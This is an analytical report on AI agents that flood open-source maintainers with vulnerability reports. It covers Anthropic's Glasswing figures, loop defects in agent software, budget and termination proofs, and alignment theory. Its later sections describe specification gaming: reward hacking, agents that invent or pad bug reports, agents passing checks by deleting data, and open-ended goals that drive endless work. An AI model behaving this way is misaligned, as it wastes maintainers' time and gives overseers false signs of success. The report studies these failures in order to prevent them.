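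Tuskira, another security vendor, calculated that maintainers were receiving about 25 of these reports a day and completing about 1.5 repairs. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes all the reports as verified, though most were not, but this error doesn't affect the ratio. Tuskira also found that maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so most of the delay came after somebody had seen it.

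Anthropic also had a queue. On 22 May it had yet to disclose 827 confirmed vulnerabilities that it considered high or critical, more than the 530 it had disclosed.

### Anthropic's reasons for the low patch count

Anthropic gave three reasons why so few bugs had patches. First, its policy normally allows 90 days before publication, most of that time remained, and it expected many more patches soon. Second, its count is probably too low, because some projects fix bugs without publishing an advisory and Anthropic has to search for those fixes with Claude. Third, it conceded that even its relatively slow pace of disclosure was adding work for people who already had too much to do.

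Later figures allow a rough test of the 90-day explanation. The 90 days had ended by 20 August for every report sent before 22 May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's total in early September as 421 patches. Even if all of those belonged to the 1,596 reports from May, nearly three quarters of the reports still had no known patch. Some of these will have been duplicates or mistakes that didn't need one, but the early date of the first count can't have been the main reason it showed so few patches.

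Anthropic also put the average time to patch one of the model's high or critical findings at two weeks. That average covers only the 75 of 530 bugs that had been patched by then. It leaves out the slow repairs that were still unfinished, so the typical time is probably a good deal longer.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its disclosures so that they had time to design patches. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company decides when to contact maintainers by the severity of a finding and by how many reports they already have. This is sensible because a finder can cut the arrival rate at once, while a volunteer project may need months to add a reviewer. But it is harder to reconcile with the argument that attackers will find the same bugs, because a bug that Anthropic holds back remains in the software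 and maintainers can't fix a bug they don't know about. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched the bug before Anthropic reported it.

### The count in November

The dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for all severities as of 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
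| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 6.6 bugs for each new patch, compared with 16.5 before the first. Yet the number of reports without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these are not waiting for repair, because the bug is not real or the maintainers have decided not to fix it.

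Maintainers probably received more reports than the table shows. In November, Anthropic stopped counting some reports after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings. In early October it had spoken of sending nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk, but a month later the dashboard showed 3,225 direct reports. Maintainers may already have spent time on the reports that Anthropic stopped counting.

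Also in October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl its 45 findings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that the service sends findings straight to projects without human review, because Anthropic's own checking had become a bottleneck. This moved the work of triage from Anthropic's staff and contractors to the maintainers, who have to request the service and can pause it. Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity and have time for more.

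Such a team may benefit from the findings. Professional testers assessed 97 high-severity and critical findings from an early version, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that Anthropic's reports to his project were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away.

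### Checking the critics' counts

Besides the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In September Garrity noticed that the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed while the dashboard showed 421 patches. His company sells information about which vulnerabilities deserve attention, so it benefits from doubts about raw counts, but outsiders can check most of his arithmetic.

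Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his update of 9 November. He divided the ledger into 4,866 findings reported but not fixed, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. These add up to 7,349, the number of entries Anthropic lists. The first two categories total 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's count of reports. The two records therefore nearly match on how many reports Anthropic sent, but the ledger shows 217 patches and the dashboard shows 629.

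Timing may explain part of the gap. Anthropic reveals which project a finding concerns only when its disclosure window closes, normally after 90 days or, if there is a patch by then, about 45 days after the patch. If the ledger marks a finding as fixed only at that point, it will always lag behind the dashboard. But the 421 patches known in early September were all more than 45 days old by 2 November, and the ledger had gained only 15 fixed entries. Unvalidated findings from OSS Scanner have no automatic 90-day deadline. If the same applied to earlier direct reports, some of their entries could stay undisclosed for much longer. Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine when the article appeared, so these explanations are guesswork.

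The headline percentages in this criticism are less fair. The article says that less than 0.5 percent of everything Glasswing found has been fixed (217 out of 37,966 is just under 0.6 percent). Most of those candidates have never reached a maintainer, so maintainers could hardly have fixed them. The fixed share of reports sent is 12 percent by the dashboard's count and 4 percent by the ledger's. The article also describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated, but that is the number left after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals, and it includes reports that no one outside Anthropic had checked.

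Garrity asks how Anthropic can claim a true-positive rate of 94.2 percent with so many duplicates and withdrawals. The rate is that high mostly because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms that the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Maintainers also need triage to establish whether the bug is new and whether it matters, which the rate does not measure.

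### How serious the bugs are

Maintainers disagree with the model most about severity. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent, according to Garrity's September analysis. Echo's study of 27 published CVEs found the same tendency. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, and only one was still critical after independent scoring and the maintainers' review.

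One of the eight was in Temporal, a system for running long business processes. Mythos described an attacker who could control the work of other users on the same system. The maintainers gave the bug a score of 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would need a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they already knew about. These conditions depend on how people install and run the software, so they are hard to work out from the source code.

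Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see when it rates a bug, and that the outside firms take this context into account. On the dashboard, though, the firms gave 88 percent of 1,868 findings exactly the same rating as Claude. Agreement may be this high because the comparison covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic prioritises serious bugs for reporting, so the ledger probably leaves out many findings that the firms had downgraded. In May, when the figures included all the assessed findings, the firms rated only 69 percent of the real ones as high or critical.

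Severity matters to this view because its urgency comes from dangerous bugs. If half of the findings rated high or critical are less serious, the shortage of repair capacity for dangerous bugs is smaller than it looks from the totals, but the shortage of triage capacity is unchanged, because someone has to read a report before downgrading it.

In June, Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and called it weird that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches. He objected especially to Anthropic's refusal to release details. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic had revealed 27 of 1,611 ledger entries at about that time.

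Anthropic has to keep some findings secret because publishing unfixed bugs would help attackers. For each hidden finding, the ledger shows a hash, a short code that anyone with the full details can compute but that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, readers can use the hash to confirm that they haven't been altered. The hash does not show that a hidden finding is real or serious, which was Schneier's main doubt. By November the dashboard listed the project and bug type for dozens of vulnerabilities, so outsiders could at least examine those.

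### Checking before reporting

GitHub and its owner Microsoft have tried passing on far fewer findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that began with thousands of raw findings. The two companies narrowed these to 99 reports, which they checked and sent privately to six open-source projects.

The pilot used a Microsoft system codenamed MDASH, which divides the work among specialised agents. According to InfoQ's (2026) description of its general design, some agents scan the code for possible vulnerabilities and others debate the candidates. Further agents validate the findings, remove duplicates, and try to exploit the bugs, to separate practical dangers from theoretical ones. When a company uses MDASH on its own code, the validated findings appear as alerts in GitHub's security tools (Microsoft, 2026).

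The reduction saves a great deal of time for the people who check the reports. At 3 hours a report, the figure used earlier for curl, 99 reports take about 300 hours to check, or 50 hours for each project. Even 2,000 raw findings, the fewest that "thousands" could mean, would take 6,000 hours. But a strict filter can discard real bugs. In Microsoft's own tests, MDASH found 96 percent of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. Those tests measure how well it rediscovers known bugs, so they are only indirect evidence of whether it discards real bugs in an unfamiliar project.

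GitHub's Security Lab, a separate team, uses AI agents for its own audits and has a person check every report before sending it. Peter Stöckli, a researcher at the lab, says in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that the lab tries to deal with false positives itself so that maintainers don't have to. Its reports include a proof of concept and usually come from a named researcher, who answers questions, works on the fix with the maintainers and helps test it. He credits this approach with the lab's 95 percent fix rate.

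That rate isn't directly comparable with Glasswing's 12 percent, which includes many recent reports and thousands that nobody had checked. But it suggests that finders can supply some of the missing repair capacity themselves. Volunteers can also fix problems quickly when the workload is manageable. After Trail of Bits reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026).

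### Firms that fix their own code

Repairs go much faster when the finder and the fixer work for the same organisation. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the three weeks after its launch in spring 2026, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says this was fast largely because businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually need volunteers and private disclosure. It did not say how many vulnerabilities the tool had found, how serious they were or how many customers took part, so the figure doesn't show that these firms fixed a larger share of the vulnerabilities found than open-source projects do.

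Better evidence on the share comes from weekly UK government events where staff used AI models to scan public code from nine departments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports 407 findings, and the departments fixed all the critical and high-risk ones they judged exploitable. The models cost £13,000 to run. The agents still produced candidate findings faster than people could validate them, and the organisers concluded that careful scoping and filtering were essential.

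Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and took part in Glasswing, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that uses agents to try to disprove each finding and reduces thousands of raw candidates to a queue of fixes. A company that scans its own systems pays for both the scans and the repairs. It benefits from every fix, and if its engineers fall behind, it can hire more or scan less.

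Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November 2026 release and more than 5,100 over the year to that point, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Other organisations then have to test and install each fix. According to Help Net Security's account of the Tuskira study, testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages and longer for encryption or regulated systems. Testing and installing fixes is the last of CNCF's four stages, and its authors expect each stage to become the bottleneck in turn.

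### Adding capacity, or needing less of it

In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for its Claude models for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects, according to SecurityWeek. The grants cover patching live vulnerabilities, automating scans and patches, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack, The Next Web (2026) reports. The credits cover model use, which CNCF had asked for, but they don't pay maintainers for their time or give employees time away from other work, which CNCF also requested. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that efforts based entirely on finding and disclosing bugs are likely to fail if they ignore the health of the projects and their ability to respond.

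Anthropic has come to doubt that repairing bugs one by one is enough. In research described in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, it argues that hunting for individual vulnerabilities scales poorly and never guarantees security. It suggests removing unnecessary access to code, which lowers the risk from every bug in that code, including undiscovered ones. Claude examined 25 large projects for code that outsiders could reach without good reason. In OpenSSH, it found that a client could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether the server's settings allowed it. The developers responded with a release that stops clients from reaching about 20 percent of the code before they log in.

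## The view that agent software lacks effective limits

Some researchers attribute endless work to the program around the model. The model only produces outputs, while ordinary code determines whether to call it again, what happens after an error, and how many other agents may start. If nothing in that code is guaranteed to stop the process, the work can continue indefinitely, whatever the goal. BabyAGI had this fault in 2023. On this view, the missing limit is a software defect that developers can find and fix much as they would a memory leak.

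This view is easier to test than the other explanations because anyone with the code can check whether it contains a limit and whether the limit works. They don't have to settle who should pay for triage or what a better goal would be.

Hou and colleagues call the defect an infinite agentic loop. A program has one if it contains a path that can lead back to its start, each pass along the path costs money or adds to stored data, and no effective limit applies to it. The path may be an ordinary loop, a retry after an error, a cycle in a workflow, or two agents handing a task back and forth.

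### A loop in bisheng

Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for building applications on language models. One of its functions sends requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot and allows them to search the web. It works like this:

1. The function sends the conversation so far to the model.
2. It reads a field in the reply that gives the reason why the output ended.
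3. If the reply is a request for a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. It returns to the first step with the longer conversation.

The loop ends only when the model's reply contains no tool requests. The function has no cap on searches and no timeout. Its "break" statement exits only a smaller loop that goes through the tool requests within one reply. If a request is for a tool other than web search, the break skips it and the outer loop sends the same conversation again.

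Each search also makes the next call more expensive, because the whole conversation goes back to the model. If it starts at h tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge) and each pass adds k more, then n passes send a total of

n × h + k × n(n − 1) / 2

If the input starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each pass, an agent sends a total of 65,000 tokens over 10 passes and 5.15 million over 100. The 100 passes cost about 79 times as much as the 10, before any discount for repeated text.

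In two other cases, a bad reply from the model triggers another call. When an assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA receives an empty reply, it adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no cap on the number of tries. LiteRAG, a smaller project, requests a plan from the model until the program can read the answer, and it ignores the errors that would show why it can't. If the model keeps returning the same unreadable format, the program will keep sending requests.

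### How IAL-Scan looks for loops

Searching code for loop statements would find many harmless loops and miss many that matter. Much of the repetition comes from agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. For example, if a developer declares that step B follows step A and step A follows step B, the framework runs the cycle without a visible loop in the developer's code.

Hou and colleagues therefore built IAL-Scan, which analyses a Python project without running it and recognises eight frameworks. It first lists the project's model calls, tool calls, loops, changes to stored data, and limits in a common format. It then connects these in a graph showing the order in which they can occur, including hidden steps that a framework adds. It searches the graph for groups of points in which every point can be reached from every other, because all repetition must occur inside such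 a group. It discards groups that no agent can reach, groups without costly actions, and familiar harmless loops such as reading a list of results page by page.

The tool then tests whether a limit covers each remaining path. It identifies what controls the repetition, which may be a fixed counter, the model's output, the result of a tool call or an error. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, and a numerical cap counts only if it restricts the whole path. Suppose a developer allows an agent 10 turns, and a second agent reviews the result and sends it back whenever it finds a fault. The cap limits each run of the first agent to 10 turns, but nothing limits the number of runs.

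### What the scan found and what it may have missed

The researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 repositories of agent applications, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The tool analysed the code and found 340 possible failures in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed these to 74 warnings, and two of the researchers independently read the code behind each one. They confirmed 68 of the warnings (91.9 percent) as real failures, spread across 47 projects. The other six concerned real loops that had a limit the tool missed, such as a framework's default cap of three iterations.

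Uncapped retries were the most common failure, with 17 cases. Another 16 were tool-calling loops like the one in bisheng, and 14 were multi-agent conversations with no limit on turns.

Developers should take these warnings seriously, but precision doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed. The researchers partly checked for missed loops by running two simpler methods, a coding agent and a model that read files one at a time, on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate. They examined the 239 places that only these methods had flagged and found seven more failures, so IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known failures, or 91 percent. The true share is probably lower. The coding agent found only 50 of the 68 and reached its time or error limit in 75 projects, so it will have missed some of the same loops as IAL-Scan. The other 6,285 projects were not checked this way. The results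 also vary between runs, with the filter keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on identical candidates.

The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of those scanned. Unless the tool misses most cases, the defect is uncommon in published agent software, at least in a form visible in the code. The cases were confirmed by reading the programs rather than watching them run, so each is a loop that could continue without limit but was not observed doing so.

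Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where an agent's lack of progress can be recognised only from the meaning of what it does. For example, an agent capped at 500 steps might spend 490 of them searching for the same thing in different words. They would exclude this case because the program has an effective bound. They would also exclude BabyAGI's sample run, which ended at its cap without a weather report, for the same reason.

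Most of the identified harm would fall on the operator. In 65 of the 68 cases, the loop could run up model charges and tie up the model service, and in 5 it could exhaust the limits of an outside service. Because these are mainly cases of an agent adding to its own work, they are weaker evidence about maintainers receiving too many reports, although a loop that files a ticket on every pass would affect maintainers too.

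### Limits on a single run

Agent frameworks already offer most of the limits these projects lacked. OpenAI's Agents SDK stops a run with an error when it exceeds its maximum number of turns, and LangChain's documentation warns that disabling its cap may cause an infinite loop. Developers still leave the limits out, switch them off, or attach them to the wrong part of the program, and each kind of limit also misses some cases.

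| Limit | What it restricts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum turns | passes through one agent's loop | an outer loop that restarts the agent |
| Recursion limit | steps through a workflow, or levels of nested calls | expensive work inside one step |
| Timeout | elapsed time | heavy spending by many agents at once |
| Token or money budget | use of the model | cheap actions that cost other people a lot |
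| Repetition detector | attempts that change nothing | attempts that keep making useless changes |
| Replanning cap | the number of fresh plans | a long run within one plan |

A replanning cap is necessary even when each plan has a limit on attempts, because many systems respond to a failed plan by writing a new one with a new allowance of attempts.

Two recent products cover only part of this list. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) reviewed a component that Microsoft added to its Agent Framework in July 2026 and an open-source system that DeepSeek published in August. Microsoft's component caps iterations within each request, but they found no documented limit on tokens or time that would stop a run in progress. DeepSeek's system caps the number of rounds and leaves limits on tokens, price and time for later. Both products were changing quickly at the time of the review.

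Money is harder to limit than turns because the cost of a call depends on how much the model writes. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects models and an arrangement of agents in advance to fit a budget, assuming 500 input tokens per call and the longest output seen in 50 sample tasks. On mathematics and programming problems, it cut costs by up to 86 percent at similar accuracy. But the estimate can be wrong, and the training method's penalty for runs that go over budget implies that some can. To enforce a strict money limit, software has to set aside the largest possible cost of each call before making it, and stop the run if too little remains.

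### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Limits on individual agents are not enough when agents can start others. Suppose an agent may take 100 steps and start five sub-agents. Each sub-agent gets its own 100 steps and may start five more, down to three levels below the first agent. The total can reach 156 agents and 15,600 steps without any agent exceeding its own limit.

The remedy is to take a sub-agent's budget out of its parent's:

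parent's own use + budgets given to its sub-agents ≤ parent's budget

The first agent might keep 40 of its 100 steps and give 12 to each of five sub-agents. If one of those starts further agents, their steps come out of its 12. The total can never exceed 100. An agent with no sub-agents stays within its own budget. A parent's total is the steps it used itself plus those its sub-agents used, and the rule ensures that this fits within its budget. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the first agent. Since every agent needs at least one step to act, no more than 100 agents can ever act. The spawn rate may be above 1 for a while, but the chain ends when the steps run out.

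*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to six quantities at once: iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. Retries come out of the same allowance as first attempts, so a failing agent can't get extra budget by trying again. The paper's software checks the whole plan before the first model call and rejects a plan that grants more than the parent has.

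The rule is easy to get slightly wrong, as its own worked example shows. A coordinating agent has a budget of 30 iterations and 100 tool calls, and the budgets of its three sub-agents add up to the same amounts. The example treats this as acceptable because it compares only the sub-agents' total with the coordinator's budget. The full rule also counts the coordinator's own use, so the coordinator could not take a single step itself.

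Their proof also assumes that each tool call has a fixed, known cost. When costs vary, as they do with model outputs, the guarantee covers only the expected total, and a single run may exceed the budget. Talluri and colleagues report that one budget check takes less than a millionth of a second, so speed is no reason to leave it out. They tested on a stand-in for a coding benchmark and have not yet shown how often real tasks finish within the budgets.

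### A proof that a run will end

Bhardwaj and colleagues go further and prove that a whole system of agents will stop, even if it can send finished work back for repair. Their basic unit is the bounded loop, in which a worker (the agent) attempts the task, a gate checks the result, and a budget caps the number of attempts. The program alternates between the worker and the gate until the gate passes the work or the attempts run out.

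A process must end if some whole number falls at every step and cannot go below zero. Here that number is the attempts left. If the budget allows 10, the number falls by one with each attempt, so there can be no eleventh, whatever the worker outputs. The number of tasks waiting in BabyAGI's list cannot be used this way, because it grew with every cycle.

A larger job consists of several bounded loops, each of which starts when the ones it depends on have finished. If a later step fails because of a mistake in an earlier one, the system can reopen the earlier step and everything that depends on it, and give them all a fresh set of attempts. This is useful, but the number of attempts left can then go up, so the simple proof no longer works.

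They solve this with a second allowance, for repairs, which belongs to the whole run and which nothing can restore. Suppose a job has three steps with 4, 3 and 3 attempts, 10 in all, and the run may make two repairs. Consider the quantity

11 × (repairs left) + (attempts left)

It starts at 32. An attempt lowers it by 1. A repair lowers the first part by 11 and raises the second by at most 10, so the total still falls by at least 1. The run must therefore end after at most 32 such events, which are 30 attempts and 2 repairs. (Their own proof compares the two numbers in order of priority instead of adding them, but the idea is the same.) In general, if R is the number of repairs allowed,

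total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of the attempts allowed at each step)

The steps have to share one repair allowance. If each step had its own, and a repair restored it along with the attempts, two steps could send work back to each other forever without breaking any limit. The count must also survive a crash, or each restart would bring a new allowance, so their program reads it from a saved log. When they removed this safeguard to see whether a test would catch the change, the test never finished.

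The proof assumes that every call to the worker or the gate ends, because an agent that hangs on its first attempt never uses its second. It also assumes that no step is waiting for a person's approval. The theorem covers only stopping, so a run that uses up its attempts and achieves nothing is consistent with it. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' loops used its full budget and stopped as proved on every run, but they discovered that the agent program had been returning empty output and had never done any work.

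### How much a run can use

All the numbers in the formula are in a configuration file, so an operator can calculate the figure of 30 attempts before authorising the run. A similar guarantee applies to time. The operator sets a total W and reserves part of it, r, which must be less than half. No attempt may start or continue after W − r. The worker can use the reserve to write notes on what it did and what remains, so all its work still fits within W.

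The gate may run beyond that point, because a check that stops halfway produces no result. If one check can take up to G, the whole run takes at most W + G. In their software G normally equals W, so a run with a one-hour limit can last two hours.

They prove a bound on attempts and elapsed time, though they describe it as a bound on spending. Their software also accepts a cap on tokens, and doesn't treat usage as free when a provider fails to report it. To cap spending in money, an operator has to add further limits, because 30 attempts could cost almost any amount if nothing limits the tokens in each. With a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $5 per million tokens, they would cost at most $30.

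To test the limit on attempts, the researchers used a simple scripted worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt, with a cap of 10 attempts. Runs with up to 10 faulty records took one attempt per record, and runs with 12 or 16 stopped at the cap. They also tested a repetition detector that halts a run after three attempts in a row without a change. In four trials, it stopped the run exactly when predicted, saving three to seven attempts. These tests confirm that the program counts correctly, as intended, but do not show how a real agent behaves near a limit. The researchers also ran four commercial agents on four tasks each, but all 16 runs succeeded at the first attempt.

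### Checking that the work is finished

Many agent systems end a step when the agent reports that it is finished. DeepSeek's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration". In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, only the gate can end a step successfully. The gate does not receive the worker's account of its work, and the worker cannot change the gate's code. The program records each verdict in a log that outsiders can later check for alterations. The gate prevents an agent from stopping too early by falsely claiming success. It also helps limit endless work, because the run ends as soon as the result passes, even if the worker would have kept adding to it.

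The design depends on reliable gates. The researchers examined the gates in their own collection of 69 tasks and found 47 defects. One task was to repair a set of accounts so that debits equalled credits and every transaction had a category. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting everything. The repaired gates rejected all 209 test items that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. The researchers then tried a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content, and 14 of 60 spoiled items passed. This 23 percent error rate applies only to these gates, which the same team had written. But it shows that a perfect score on tests that guided the repairs is little evidence that gates will catch other kinds of damage.

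### Limits that existed only in the configuration file

The same researchers found that one of their own limits had hardly worked. All 69 tasks had a declared maximum running time, which the software recorded and displayed to the operator. However, the software checked this limit only between attempts, so a task with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default stopped it.

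Enforcing the limit revealed a second mistake. For 65 of the tasks, the declared limit was 60 seconds for up to 10 attempts, or 6 seconds each. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, and one took 271. Nobody had noticed that the limit was unrealistic because it had never stopped anything. The limit is now 90 seconds per attempt. The repetition detector had also been broken. It compared the files with a copy made at the start of the run instead of with the previous attempt, so after one change every later attempt looked productive.

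These failures support the engineering view, since even people studying limits closely shipped some that didn't work. They also show a weakness in judging a program by the limits it declares. The researchers suggest asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces a limit, since without such a test nobody knows whether the limit works.

### Bounded runs can still overload people

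Even if every limit works, a system can produce more reports than anyone can read, like the earlier scan that stopped after 500 findings. The limits apply to a single run and don't restrict how many runs an operator starts or how many operators examine the same project. If each run may file at most three reports and an operator starts one every hour, the runs can file up to 504 reports a week even though each one ends on time. An operator also has a financial reason to fix a loop that wastes model calls, but no such reason to fix one that wastes only a maintainer's time.

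A cap can also stop useful work. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, independent of the others, a cap of five attempts leaves 17 percent of tasks unfinished and a cap of ten leaves 3 percent. A large task may need more time than any single run allows, and if each run starts from nothing, the task will never be finished.

For this second problem, Bhardwaj and colleagues rely on the reserved time, in which a worker can leave notes for the next run. The repetition detector also helps, because it lets an operator set a high cap without a stalled run using all of it. Both are sensible, but their experiments do not measure whether the notes help a later run finish.

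Raising the cap on attempts also raises the chance that a bad result will be accepted, because the worker submits its result to the same gate after every attempt and needs to pass only once. If the gate wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad results, a worker that never produces a good one will still pass in about 40 percent of runs with 10 attempts. In a search for bugs, more attempts could therefore produce more false findings that appear to have been checked.

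The reply to the first problem is more modest. Limits on a run make it possible to calculate even the figure of 504, though they were never meant to match the output to what its readers can handle. An operator could also add reports to the budget, alongside tokens and seconds, and the division rule would then prevent sub-agents from raising the total number allowed. This would cap what one operator sends, but not what maintainers receive from everyone. The right cap would still depend on the maintainers' backlog, which the agent's program normally cannot access.

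A gate needs a condition that finished work can satisfy, such as "every transaction has a category." If the instruction is to find bugs, a gate can check each finding, but it has no obvious way to check that no bugs are left. The budget then has to end the run, regardless of how many bugs remain.

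## The view that the goal itself has no stopping point

One view from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, is that the goal itself is the underlying cause of endless work. The goal "find bugs" doesn't specify how many bugs are enough, how sure the agent should be that none remain, or how much the search may burden other people. A budget ends each run, but an agent that strongly pursues such a goal has a reason to use the whole budget, and the next one as well.

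This view draws on the theory of optimisers, which compare the actions open to them by how well each one serves a goal and take the best they can find. Anything the goal leaves out has no weight. If one more report raises the score slightly, and the maintainers' time isn't part of the score, the optimiser sends the report. A human contractor with the same instruction would probably stop eventually, because contractors have other work and can guess what the client wants. Much of the theory is older than today's agents, and people disagree about how far it applies to language models.

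### Specification gaming and runaway optimisation

In specification gaming, an agent raises its score without producing the result its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions a collection of about 60 examples from AI research. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead. A bug-finding agent that earns a point for every report could similarly invent bugs or report trivial ones.

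In runaway optimisation, the agent may produce exactly what its author asked for, but it keeps going after more has stopped being useful. The account that filed 120 apparently valid issues with QEMU within a few minutes is an example. Each issue may deserve a fix, but the project can't use 120 of them at once. A flood of valid reports is therefore runaway optimisation, even without specification gaming.

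A report of an invented bug is worthless even if it is the only one the agent sends, whereas a report of a real bug is welcome by itself and becomes a burden only when hundreds of others arrive with it. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Requiring a proof of concept removes invented bugs but not a surplus of valid ones.

Some cases involve both gaming and a goal with no stopping point. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that steered a boat in a racing game and earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. It went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. This was gaming because the boat never finished the race, and it was endless because the number of points had no maximum. A bug-finding agent with an endless goal could also drift into gaming. It might report serious bugs until they become hard to find, then keep its count rising by reporting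 faults that no user will ever meet, like the improbable combinations of options in curl's queue.

The boundary also depends on what the operator intended. An agent that delivers thousands of real bugs has done the intended job to excess if the operator wanted a list of them. But if the operator wanted safer software, and the number of reports delays the repair of dangerous bugs, the agent has followed the wording of the goal but not its purpose, which is specification gaming in the broad sense.

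### Why a finite goal may not be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that asking an AI for a fixed amount might not give it a stopping point. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter, illustrates this over-verification argument with an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made ten, it can still become slightly more certain of the count. If nothing else matters to it, becoming more certain is always better than stopping.

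Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives a similar example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron by 1 pm. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing from filling a second cauldron. But it can never be certain that the first one is full, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. Another bucket very slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop. The deadline limits how long this lasts, but not how much effort the broomstick makes before then.

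A bug search can have the same structure. Suppose the goal is to make sure that a file contains no memory errors, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The chance that an error remains starts at 1 and halves with each pass over the file, so after n passes it is 1/2ⁿ. The nth pass therefore raises the chance of success by 1/2ⁿ, and it is worthwhile as long as this gain outweighs the resources it uses.

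| Pass | Gain from the pass, and chance an error remains | Gain minus a cost of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 0.008 | −0.002 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | −0.01 |

If each pass carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent stops after six passes. Without a penalty it never stops, because every pass still brings some gain, even though the twentieth adds only about one millionth.

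The penalty for each pass doesn't have to be accurate. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the agent would stop after nine passes instead of six. But this depends on the gains shrinking quickly. If the agent earns points for every suspected bug, and each pass turns up new suspicions worth 0.05, a penalty of 0.01 will never stop it.

When the agent stops also depends on whose costs its goal includes. Suppose each pass costs the operator 0.001 in model fees and takes up maintainers' time worth 0.05, because they have to check what it flags. An agent that counts only the fees makes nine passes, while one that counts both stops after four. The first agent's goal omits the maintainers' time, which is the externality they complain about.

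People seldom check things endlessly, largely because they have other uses for their time. The over-verification argument therefore applies most directly to an agent that has one goal and gives up nothing by checking. It also assumes that the agent responds to any gain, however small, and several proposed remedies start by changing how the agent responds to small gains.

### Goals that an agent can finish

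Arbital defines a task as a goal that an agent can achieve as fully as possible within a limited part of the world, in a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always gives a better result. Neither is "find bugs". An operator could make it more like a task by asking the agent to examine one component for two hours and report at most five memory errors that an outsider could trigger.

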